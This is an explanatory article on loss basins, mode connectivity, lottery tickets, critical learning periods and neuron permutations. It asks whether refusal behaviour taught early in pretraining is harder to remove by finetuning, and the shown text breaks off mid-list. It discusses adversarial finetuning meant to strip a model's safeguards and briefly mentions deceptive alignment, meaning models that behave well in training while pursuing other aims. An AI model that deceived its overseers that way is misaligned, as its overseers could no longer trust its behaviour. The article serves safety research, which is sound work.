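# Whether early pretraining fixes a network's loss basin, and whether safety learned early is harder to remove

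## Loss basins, barriers and the stages of training

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it does its task well. If a researcher copies a partly trained network and finishes training the two copies separately, they end with different weights, but those weights often lie in the same region of low error, called a loss basin. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found this in image classifiers whose copies had shared only an early stretch of training.

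The same question bears on the safety of large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Further training on a new task, called finetuning, can erode that behaviour, even when the new task is harmless. If early training settles which basin a model ends in, and finetuning rarely moves the model out of it, then safety taught early might survive later finetuning better than safety added at the end. To establish this, researchers would have to show that a model's basin, which is defined by weights and loss, is linked to its refusal behaviour.

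### How training moves the weights

The loss measures how badly a network does on some data. A language model's loss is high when the model gives little probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. Researchers picture each possible setting of the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss as the height of the ground at that point, which is why they talk about landscapes and basins. The picture is slightly misleading because a space with a billion dimensions has far more ways around a hill than real ground does.

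Training goes downhill in small steps. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, write the step in its simplest form:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. If the learning rate is 0.0003 and the gradient for some weight is 2, that weight falls by 0.0006. Real training programs also rescale the gradient and change the learning rate over the run, usually lowering it towards the end. A high rate can carry a network over a ridge, while a low one tends to keep it near where it started, so whether finetuning moves the network out of its basin presumably depends in part on the learning rate used.

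Calculating the gradient over a whole dataset at every step would take too much compute, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small batch of examples. The order of the examples is random, and Frankle and colleagues treat this randomness as noise. Two runs that start from the same weights and use the same data can take different paths through the loss landscape because the data is in a different order.

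Researchers can use that noise to find when the outcome becomes fixed. They train a network for some number of steps, copy it, and train each copy to the end with its own data order. The copies are *sibling networks*, and the step at which the network is copied is the *splitting step*. The *commitment point* is the earliest splitting step after which siblings finish in the same basin.

### Measuring the barrier

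To find out whether two trained networks share a basin, researchers follow the straight line from one to the other and record the error along the way. Call the two sets of weights W₁ and W₂. Every point on the line is itself a network, with weights

aW₁ + (1 − a)W₂, where a runs from 0 to 1.

If a weight is 0.2 in one network and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.4 at the midpoint, and all the other weights are mixed the same way. Researchers test these in-between networks without training them. There is no general reason to expect them to work, since a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights and the average of two good networks can be useless.

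The *barrier* is the highest error on this line minus the mean error of the two endpoints. If the endpoints have error rates of 8% and 9%, and the error peaks at 30% between them, the mean is 8.5% and the barrier is 21.5 percentage points. If the error never rose above 9%, the barrier would be half a point. Frankle and colleagues test 30 evenly spaced values of a and count any barrier under 2 points as no barrier, to allow for noise.

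Two trained networks with a barrier of about zero have *linear mode connectivity*. (A "mode" here is just a solution that a training run ends at.)

*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still uses the endpoint mean, with loss in place of error, but applies the definition only to endpoints with roughly equal losses. This restriction makes sense because the formula can otherwise give a positive barrier for a path with no hump. For example, if the error climbs steadily from 8% at one endpoint to 20% at the other, the endpoint mean is 14%, so the formula gives a barrier of 6 points.

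Some papers therefore subtract the interpolated endpoint loss instead of the mean. *REPAIR* (2022) gives the formula and credits it to Entezari and colleagues. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss at any point on the line exceeds a × loss(W₁) + (1 − a) × loss(W₂). Under this definition, the steady climb from 8% to 20% has a barrier of zero. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) also uses this version, and notes that it keeps a difference between the endpoints' losses from counting as a barrier. The choice hardly matters for the pair with errors of 8% and 9%, since the interpolated version gives a barrier between 21 and 22 points, depending on where the peak falls. It matters much more when one endpoint is a pretrained model and the other is a finetuned version of it, because their losses on the finetuning task can be far apart.

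The size of a barrier also depends on the data used to measure it. Frankle and colleagues mostly report error on held-out test images. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) report loss on the training data because they are interested in the landscape where training takes place. The choice of data matters for safety because loss on web text or mathematics problems could stay flat along the line between two language models, even if the models along that line differ sharply in how often they refuse harmful requests.

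### Straight lines, curved paths and two meanings of "basin"

Two networks are *mode connected* if a path of low loss, straight or curved, joins them. In 2018 two research groups found such paths between networks that had been trained separately. One group needed only two straight segments joined at a bend, according to Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026). If nearly every good network connects to nearly every other by some curve, a low-loss curve between two of them is poor evidence that early training did anything in particular. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) use only straight lines for this reason in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*. Kwok and colleagues add a practical reason. Averaging two models' weights to merge them produces a model on the straight line between them, so the merged model works only if loss is low along that line.

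Straight paths of low loss between trained networks are much less common than curved ones. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), researchers usually find straight paths when the networks shared an early part of their training, or after rearranging one network's internal units to match the other's.

A *basin* is a region of weight space in which straight lines of low loss join the trained networks. Neyshabur and colleagues remark that the literature often uses the word loosely, and they formally define a basin as a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Across the set, the loss differs from its average by no more than a small tolerance, in expectation. Just past the edge, the expected loss is higher than that average by at least twice the tolerance.

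In practice, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between two networks to infer whether they share a basin, but this inference can be wrong. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that although a high barrier shows that two networks sit in different convex basins, concluding that a zero barrier puts them in the same one requires an extra assumption. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) notes that low loss along the line between every pair in a group is necessary for a shared convex basin but not sufficient. For example, three networks could sit at the corners of a triangle with low loss along its edges and high loss in the middle.

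Recent work on language models also uses "basin" in a different sense. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) move a single model's weights further and further in a random direction and record its benchmark score, the share of test items it gets right or handles safely. The score stays level at first and then collapses. A *capability basin* is the range of random weight changes over which the score stays level. Chen and colleagues distinguish a "basic" capability basin for general language ability, which pretraining creates, from "specific" ones for skills such as coding, mathematics or safety.

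A basin in the original sense describes the line between trained networks, whereas a capability basin describes the region around one network. The quantity measured also differs. Chen and colleagues score each answer as right or wrong, and they note that the flat-bottomed shape appears mainly with such benchmarks. When they use likelihoods instead, the landscape is smooth, because likelihood falls as a model becomes less confident, even if it still gives the same answer. Even a wide capability basin for safety doesn't guarantee that safety will survive finetuning, because finetuning doesn't push weights in random directions. The definitions also allow a model to leave its capability basin for safety while loss stays low along the straight line between it and the model it came from.

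### Where in training a model learns to refuse

Language models go through several stages of training on different data, and "early" can refer to any of them. *Pretraining* comes first. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes it as the stage in which a model acquires general capabilities by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. *Midtraining* follows, near the end of base-model training, on a smaller, more selective mix of data that typically includes more code, mathematics and worked instructions. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, using instructions, human or automated preferences, and examples of refusal.

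Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published every stage of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtrained them on 100 billion, and then used another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to teach them to handle long documents. Post-training has three steps: supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. For the larger reasoning model, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

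Midtraining has no clear boundaries, and Liu and colleagues observe that the term has no standard definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes phases that change both the learning-rate schedule and the quality of the data. Liu and colleagues distinguish midtraining, which keeps some general text in the data, from *continued pretraining*, which typically switches entirely to specialised text. The Olmo 3 midtraining mix already contains instruction data, included to prepare for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues also ran this stage twice in parallel for their larger model and merged the results, so combining sibling networks is already an ordinary part of building a language model.

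Models usually learn to refuse late in training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most production systems still add safety after pretraining is complete. Safety data can be a small part of post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the data list for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, in which CoCoNot, one of the safety sets, supplies 10,957 of about 2.1 million supervised examples and 2,203 of about 150,000 preference pairs.

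Some developers now teach the desired behavior at several stages of training. Sam and colleagues turn the most harmful pretraining documents into conversations in which the model declines a request, and mix these into the pretraining text. Using data meant for post-training during pretraining is called *early exposure*. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and the usual safety finetuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents about its "Model Spec", the developer's account of how the model should behave. Anthropic aligns its Claude models with similar synthetic documents, then with supervised examples and reinforcement learning.

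One concern about adding safety training late is that it changes only a model's surface behavior. Sam and colleagues cite earlier findings that post-training often affects only the first few tokens of a response, which would explain why a little more training can undo its effects. They also raise the opposite concern, that safety data introduced too early may hold back a model that has not yet learned the basics of language. Neither concern involves loss basins, and a model could keep its early safety training for reasons unrelated to the shape of the loss landscape, such as having seen many more examples of refusal by the end of training.

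After a model is released, other people may finetune it. *Ordinary finetuning* is further training on a harmless task, such as solving mathematics problems, with no intent to weaken safety. *Adversarial finetuning* is further training meant to remove a safeguard or restore a capability that the developer suppressed. Many papers call the ordinary kind "benign", but Chen and colleagues use "benign" only for training on data similar to the model's original data, and call the rest "normal". For adversarial finetuning, the useful measure is often the number of steps or tokens it takes to undo the behaviour, since a determined attacker may eventually succeed.

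Two finetuned versions of one released model are also sibling networks, but they share all of pretraining and post-training before they split. Siblings that split one percent of the way into pretraining share only that first one percent. A low barrier between the finetuned pair is therefore much weaker evidence for early commitment to a basin than a low barrier between the pair that split during pretraining.

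## The case that early training fixes the outcome

If a network commits to a basin early in training, sibling networks should finish in the same basin even when they have shared very little training. Frankle and colleagues tested this in 2020, and their results are the main evidence for early commitment. Research on pruning, degraded training images and transfer from text to code, most of it from 2017 to 2022, also suggests that early training has effects that later training doesn't remove. This evidence is preliminary because the networks were small by current standards, most of them classified images, and none of the experiments measured safety.

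### Splitting a network partway through training

Frankle and colleagues trained five image classifiers. LeNet, the smallest, classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 classify images from ImageNet, a much larger dataset. They made copies of each network after k steps of training, for many values of k, and gave each copy its own data order and random image alterations.

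They averaged each barrier over nine combinations of starting weights and data order. Their 2-point threshold is a judgement call, though earlier researchers had seen error rise by similar amounts along the low-loss curves between separately trained networks.

When k is zero, the copies share only their random starting weights. For four of the five networks this isn't enough, and the error between the finished copies climbs to the level of random guessing. LeNet is the exception, with a rise of less than one point. The other four commit later (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

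| Network | Dataset | Commitment point | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | before training starts | – | 1.7% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.5%) | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | about 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | about 33% | 22% |

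These networks settle into a loss basin well before they finish learning. ResNet-20 does so by step 2,000, when it still makes three times as many errors as it will at the end and its weights are closer to their random starting values than to their final ones. VGG-16's weights are also closer to their starting values when it settles. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are already closer to their final weights by that point in their training, so "early" describes them less well.

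After a network commits to a basin, its final weights can still vary a lot. When two copies of a ResNet-20 are trained separately from step 2,000, the distance between their final weights is more than half the distance from the initial weights to the final ones. Every weighted average of the two final networks still works, so the basin must be wide.

Copies that split later have fewer steps left in which to drift apart, so the barrier might shrink for that reason alone. To check this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after the split and gave every copy a full training run, whatever the value of k. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. This control covered only ResNet-20 and VGG-16, not the two larger networks, whose copies had lost 16% to 20% of their training time by the commitment point.

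The larger networks' results also depend on whether error is measured on training or test images. On training images, ResNet-50 commits later than epoch 18, and Inception-v3 doesn't commit at any splitting step tested. The evidence for early commitment is therefore strong for two small networks on CIFAR-10 and weaker for the ImageNet networks. It also covers only noise from data order and image alterations, whereas Kwok and colleagues have since perturbed single weights.

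### Lottery tickets and rewinding

Frankle and colleagues also used the splitting experiment to explain a puzzle about pruning, which means deleting weights by fixing them at zero. Researchers had long been able to delete around 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but a network this sparse usually learned badly when trained from scratch.

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found exceptions. Their hypothesis is that a network with random starting weights already contains a much smaller subnetwork that could match the full network's accuracy if it trained alone, in no more steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because it happened to draw good starting weights. To find one, they use *iterative magnitude pruning*:

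1. Train the full network to the end.
2. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the surviving weights to the values they had before training.
4. Train this smaller network, then go back to step 2.

Seven rounds of pruning leave about 21% of the weights, since 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21. A LeNet pruned this far reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network did. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights, the subnetwork took 2.5 times as long as the winning ticket and ended half a point less accurate. A ticket therefore depends on its starting weights as well as its connections. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) supports the same view with a toy model, in which a ticket consists of a mask (the record of which weights survive) and the initial values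 of those weights.

The method failed on larger networks. With standard training settings, the pruned ResNet-20 lost 3.2 points of accuracy, VGG-16 lost 2.8, and ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 lost 2.4 each. These pruned networks did about as well as ones with the same connections but fresh random weights, so the original starting values no longer gave any advantage.

*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) got around this with *rewinding*, which resets the surviving weights to their values at some step k early in training instead of their values at the start. The 2020 paper then ran the splitting experiment on the rewound subnetworks. A ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights regained full accuracy when k was about 500, or 0.8% of training. At about the same k, copies trained on different data orders began to end up in the same basin. Accuracy also recovered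 at about the point where the subnetwork became stable to data order in VGG-16 (1.6% of the way through training), ResNet-50 (5.5%) and Inception-v3 (3.5%).

Unlike a full network, a sparse network must be stable before it can reach full accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-20 trains well from step zero, even though copies trained from the same starting weights end in different basins, presumably because it has so many weights that good solutions are common. A sparse network has far fewer weights, and its mask comes from one finished network in one basin. If training hasn't settled into that basin by the rewind point, retraining can take the subnetwork to a different one, where the mask is no better than an arbitrary choice of weights.

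Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Pruning confines the network to the slice of weight space where the deleted weights are zero. The mask, which specifies the weights to delete, is useful if this slice passes through the basin where the previous round of pruning ended. At high sparsity, they found no barrier between the solutions of successive rounds exactly when both solutions matched the full network's accuracy. They also perturbed networks' weights at the rewind point. When that point was late enough for pruning to work, any two networks as far apart as the starting points of successive rounds still trained into the same linearly connected region.

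This last result is stronger than stability to data order, because deleting a fifth of the remaining weights pushes the network in a specific direction and training still brings it back. The same result in a language model would support the hope that a model returns to its early behavior after a disturbance.

On ImageNet, however, Paul and colleagues found barriers between the first and last fully accurate solutions, even though each solution connected to the next. A series of small moves that cross no barrier can therefore end at a solution with a barrier between it and the first. A language model finetuned several times could perhaps drift out of its original basin in the same way.

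Some of these barriers may come from the method of averaging. The signals inside an averaged network tend to vary less than they should, a problem known as variance collapse. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* and found that pruned and full solutions from the same starting weights share a basin. They also found that a mask from one network, which works badly in another with different starting weights, works better once it is rearranged to fit the second network's basin. This supports the idea that a mask encodes information about a particular basin.

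Early commitment matters in practice for lottery tickets, because sparse subnetworks that haven't committed are less accurate. But Frankle and colleagues found this link only over a range of sparsities. For ResNet-20, stability and full accuracy coincided when between 13.4% and 51.2% of the weights remained. Commitment had no such effect on accuracy in networks trained with all their weights, which is how language models are normally trained.

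### Damage that later training does not repair

A different kind of experiment trains a network on bad data early and then tests whether good data can make up for it. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) took the idea from animal development. A kitten that can't see properly through one eye in its first months may never see well through it, even after the eye is clear.

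One experiment imitated a cataract by shrinking each CIFAR-10 image from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging it again, which blurred it. Networks trained on the blurred images for varying numbers of epochs, then on sharp images for another 160, so every network saw the same number of sharp images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors as a network that had seen only sharp images. In another version, the blur lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm around epoch 30, while the network was learning fastest, and little or none when it came later.

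The effect remained when Achille and colleagues held the learning rate constant. The usual schedule, which lowers the rate over time and so makes early mistakes harder to correct, therefore can't fully explain it.

Only some kinds of bad data cause lasting damage. Networks first trained on upside-down images or swapped labels (such as "ship" for "cat") soon recovered. Even pure noise did less harm than blur. Achille and colleagues argue that this is because noise contains no information about real images, whereas a network trained on blurred images learns not to use fine detail.

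It isn't clear which of these cases refusal training resembles. A model must understand a request about as well to refuse it as to answer it, so learning to refuse looks a bit like learning a different label for the same input, and the networks unlearned swapped labels easily. But data about harm could change how a model represents a topic, which would be closer to the blur. The image experiments can't settle this, though they give a reason to doubt that everything a network learns early will persist.

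These results also don't show that the damaged network was stuck in a bad basin. Achille and colleagues considered a similar explanation but found it hard to reconcile with their data. Under that explanation, a network would either stay trapped near a bad solution or escape completely, whereas the damage grew smoothly with the length of the blur. They suggest instead that training passes through narrow, sharply curved parts of the loss landscape before reaching a flat valley, and that the network can't rearrange itself once it has passed through them.

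Later papers found critical periods in more than one architecture. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), a network with two input pathways never learned to combine them properly if the input to one was blurred early in training. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the effect in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. There it depended on the structure of the data and the network's depth, and it seems to get worse in deeper networks.

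The closest result for language models is in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues pretrained models on ordinary text, finetuned them on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size trained only on Python. When there was plenty of Python data, the smallest pretrained models did worse than their Python-only counterparts. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*, because pretraining seems to set the weights in a way that makes it harder for the model to learn from new data.

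The researchers estimated how much Python a model of a given size needs to get within 1% of the performance it would reach with unlimited Python. Small pretrained models couldn't catch up with models trained from scratch even on 10 or 100 times that amount. But the researchers used settings tuned for training on text from scratch, and they say that better tuning might have removed this gap and that large models might behave differently.

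At first sight ossification is good news for early safety, since it means that pretrained weights resist change. The trouble is that it appeared only in small models with a great deal of finetuning data. Someone who wants to strip the safeguards from a large model is usually in the opposite position, with a big model and a small dataset. In that situation Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining speeds up new learning. They express the benefit as the amount of extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need in order to do as well:

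extra data = k × (finetuning data)^0.18 × (model size)^0.38

Here k is a fitted constant, not a splitting step. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on text was equivalent to roughly 1,000 times the finetuning data. According to the formula, a model ten times larger would gain about 2.4 times as much from pretraining. If the same holds for harmful material, pretraining would make it easier to learn from a few examples, and more so in larger models.

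### High and low path dependence

AI safety researchers discuss these questions as *path dependence*, the degree to which a trained model's behaviour depends on the details and order of its training. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which is about models that behave well in training while pursuing other aims, treats both high and low path dependence as plausible. Such models may be more likely in one case than in the other.

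If training is highly path dependent, different runs can produce very different models. The mechanisms that form early shape what the network learns next, and later training builds on them without replacing them. A developer could examine a half-trained model, while it is still fairly simple, and expect the findings to hold for the finished one. A modest amount of safety data at the right moment could have a large effect. But the effects of early accidents would also last, and another laboratory that made small errors in copying the training recipe could produce a model that behaves quite differently.

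If path dependence is low, training produces much the same model whatever route it takes. More efficient mechanisms replace the early ones, and a safety property that relied on the early ones could disappear with them, perhaps quite late and after passing every check. Early interventions would have little effect. But researchers could predict a model's behaviour from the data and the training objective without following every step, and could expect similar results from different laboratories.

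Path dependence in this sense covers both whether training runs differ from each other and whether a model keeps the traits it acquires. Either can occur without the other. Every run might learn the same early trait and keep it permanently, or runs might differ early and lose those differences later. The splitting experiment compares runs, but the durability of safety depends on whether a single model keeps its traits, so early commitment to a basin is only indirect evidence about durability.

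Language models seem to develop in broadly similar ways. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) draws on 1,314 checkpoints from 18 training runs, with six random seeds for each of three architectures. Simple patterns, such as which words tend to follow each other in short sequences, account for much of the models' behaviour, and the phases of learning are similar across the runs. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) varied the order of the training data, for example by sorting it by word frequency or by the age at which people learn words. The models went through the same broad phases in every case but spent different amounts of time in each.

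Both results suggest low path dependence, but the measures are coarse. The curriculum study fitted one five-phase statistical model to all the data orders together, which makes shared phases easier to find. Two models could also go through the same phases in learning English and still differ in how they respond to a request for help with a weapon.

A more recent result supports the opposite conclusion. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared checkpoints that had matching scores for instruction following, refusal and capability after supervised finetuning. When given identical further training, they diverged because of what they had seen in the last stretch of pretraining. A model's history can therefore affect how well its refusals hold up, even when standard tests don't detect it.

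This is evidence of path dependence in the kind of behaviour at issue here. But the influence came from data at the end of pretraining, and it mattered that this data came last. The effect also weakened as the final stretch became a smaller share of training. Training can therefore be highly path dependent even if the most recent training matters most, which would favour teaching safety late.

### The argument in four premises

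The case for early safety training can be set out as four premises, the last of which is supposed to follow from the others:

1. Language models commit to a basin early in pretraining.
2. Later finetuning stays in that basin.
3. A model that stays in its basin keeps its behaviour.
4. So safety that a model learns early is harder to remove than safety that it learns late.

The first premise extends the results of Frankle and colleagues from image classifiers to language models, which are trained quite differently. Their ResNet-20 was trained on each CIFAR-10 image about 160 times, while a language model may train on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. It is also unclear what the equivalent of 3% of training would be in a pretraining run of trillions of tokens.

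The second premise takes the results further from their original setting. Frankle's copies trained on the same data in a different order, whereas finetuning uses different data and often a different objective. The closest case that Frankle and colleagues mention is a 2019 experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter, who trained copies of a small network on separate parts of MNIST and found no barrier between them. But both copies were still learning to read handwritten digits, while a chatbot finetuned to answer questions it used to refuse is trained on data that directly contradicts its earlier training.

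*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) provides the best support for the second and third premises together. The researchers added a small box to some CIFAR-10 images, and the box's position indicated the image's class. Networks trained on these images learned to rely on the box. The researchers then finetuned the networks on images without boxes to test whether they would stop relying on it.

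Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images in which the position of a box indicated the class, then finetuned them on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the networks mostly continued to rely on the box. In one case, 60% of the original images had boxes, and the finetuning set was 2,500 images without any. The finetuned network classified 75.8% of box-free images correctly, so it had learned to recognise the objects. But its accuracy fell to 17.5% on images with randomly placed boxes, because it still relied on the box. In a related experiment, networks finetuned at these learning rates stayed linearly connected to the originals, while a large learning rate produced a loss barrier and also ended the reliance on boxes. The team then designed a finetuning method that pushes a network across a barrier and trains it to treat images with and without boxes alike. This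 method raised accuracy with random boxes from 17.5% to 73.4%.

If refusal works like the box habit, a model would stay in its basin during finetuning and keep refusing while it learned the new task, as supporters of early safety training hope. Entropic barriers, in which the noise of training pushes a network back even where the loss is flat, might help keep it there. But the finetuning images had no boxes, so nothing in them contradicted the habit. This resembles ordinary finetuning, whereas adversarial finetuning would be more like training on images whose boxes point to the wrong answer, which is a much harder test.

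Models that share all of their pretraining can still end up in different basins after finetuning. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* examined many copies of BERT, an early language model, finetuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in data order and in the random initial weights of a new output layer. They scored similarly on ordinary test sentences but fell into two groups separated by loss barriers. Models in one group tended to judge that the second sentence followed whenever it reused the words of the first, so "the lawyer called the nurse" would follow from "the nurse called the lawyer". The other group relied more on sentence structure.

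This supports the link between basins and behaviour, since a model's group predicted how it would handle the misleading sentences. There was also some early commitment within finetuning. In a similar experiment on recognising paraphrases, models near the middle of a group became more firmly part of it as training went on, while some near the edge moved to another group. But the result fits poorly with the second premise, because all of these models split into different basins only after pretraining had finished.

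The third premise also has a logical gap. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if there is a barrier between two networks even after researchers rearrange their units to match, then the networks work differently. The argument for early safety depends on the converse, that networks without a barrier work in the same way, and Lubana and colleagues say their claims allow exceptions to that. Frankle and colleagues also have some evidence against the converse. They counted the images that two unpruned siblings classified differently and found no relationship between that number and the barrier. Siblings in the same basin generally disagreed about as often as siblings in different basins.

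Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth doesn't quite follow. Post-training is a kind of finetuning, and it teaches models to refuse requests they would otherwise have answered. So either post-training leaves the basin or some behaviour can change inside it. And if later finetuning did preserve whatever a model already does, it would protect refusals learned late just as well as refusals learned early.

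The argument is stronger with a narrower third premise, that staying in a basin preserves the behaviours that distinguish it from other basins but lets more superficial behaviour change freely. Early safety data would then have an advantage if it helped determine which basin the model ends up in. Late safety data would add only a superficial habit, which a little more finetuning could remove. To test this version, researchers would need to train language models with and without early safety data, check for a barrier between them, and compare how much finetuning it takes to remove refusals from each.

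## The case that separately trained networks share one basin

Many barriers between networks may reflect the order of their units rather than differences in what they have learned. Units have no natural order, so two networks can do nearly the same calculation with their weights arranged differently, and averaging those weights can produce a network that performs badly. If this explains most barriers, different basins mostly contain similar solutions with the units reordered, and settling into a basin early fixes little about what a network learns. That would weaken the case for early commitment, which relies on barriers as signs that networks have learned different things. None of the experiments supporting the unit-order explanation measured refusals or any other safety behaviour.

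### Curved paths between separate runs

Two groups found curved low-loss paths in 2018, using different methods. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) searched for paths between separately trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and replaced the paths that still crossed regions of high loss. The loss along the final paths was essentially flat.

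Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, kept the two trained networks fixed and gave the path between them a single bend, θ, which is a full set of weights of its own. One version of their path is a Bézier curve, with points

(1 − t)²W₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²W₂, where t runs from 0 to 1.

They then trained θ to lower the loss along the whole curve. For a fully connected network, the training loss was 0.018 at the ends. It reached 0.657 on the straight line between them but never rose above 0.024 on the curve.

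Separately trained networks therefore don't sit in isolated low-loss regions. But the researchers found these curves by optimising a path between two known endpoints. Finetuning has no such target, so the existence of a low-loss path doesn't make training likely to follow it. The curves also don't explain why loss is so high along the straight line between two good networks.

### Swapping two neurons

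Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network multiplies each neuron's output by that neuron's outgoing weight and adds the two products. Suppose the first neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the second has −1 and 3. Swapping the neurons along with their weights leaves the sum the same for every x, but moves the network to a different point in weight space.

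| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Swapped | −1, 1 | 3, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Midpoint | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The midpoint network outputs zero whatever its input. There can therefore be a large barrier between two networks that compute exactly the same function.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general case. A two-layer network can be written as Bη(Ax), where A and B hold the weights of the first and second layers and η is the function that each neuron applies. Reordering the neurons with a permutation matrix P turns A into PA and B into BPᵀ, and the two changes cancel because PᵀP is the identity matrix. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! possible orders, a number with more than a thousand digits. Neither the usual random starting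 weights nor gradient descent favours any particular order, so separate runs arrive at different orders by chance.

If differences in neuron order cause the barriers, the barriers should shrink when neurons are not interchangeable. Researchers have tested this by freezing some of each neuron's weights at random constants, using the same constants in every run. Separately trained networks of this kind sometimes have no barrier between them, even when their neurons are not rearranged. Other attempts to break the symmetry fail, and Bürgin and colleagues trace this to the data. Real inputs vary in relatively few directions, so a neuron with some frozen weights may still be able to compute the same function as any other neuron on the inputs it receives.

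### Matching neurons after training

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in neuron order account for nearly all of the loss barrier between separately trained networks. They proposed that if the networks are wide enough, some reordering of one network's neurons will very probably bring the barrier between the two close to zero.

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) distinguish weak and strong versions of this idea in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*. In the weak version, any two networks can be joined, but a network may need a different order of its neurons for each partner. In the strong version, one order per network works for all partners. Only the strong version would put all the networks in a single basin, and experiments on pairs can't establish it.

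Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, found the reorderings in practice. One of their three algorithms, weight matching, needs no data:

1. Hold one network fixed and pick a layer of the other.
2. Pair each neuron in that layer with one in the fixed network, so that the paired neurons' weights are as similar as possible overall.
3. Reorder the layer to match, and adjust the next layer so that the function stays the same.
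4. Do the same for the other layers, and repeat until the pairing stops changing.

Their methods could join large, separately trained ResNets within minutes and with no barrier, but the networks had to be very wide. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 needed 32 times its usual width and VGG-16 needed four times. Kiss and colleagues found that barriers between ResNet-20s stayed large after alignment at the usual width and at twice that width. Ainsworth and colleagues had the same trouble with thin networks, and suspected that reordering was only part of the explanation.

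*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) adapts weight matching to models that send each input through only some of their parts. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for a family of networks without the function η, low-loss paths connect all the best solutions once reordering is allowed, though the paths need not be straight.

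### Aligning billion-parameter language models

Language models are transformers, a type of network with more symmetries than the image classifiers have. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used these symmetries to align pairs of models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Four kinds of change leave a transformer's output the same:

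- rotating or rescaling the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, provided all the layers' weights change to match;
- reordering the attention heads, which are parallel units that move information between words;
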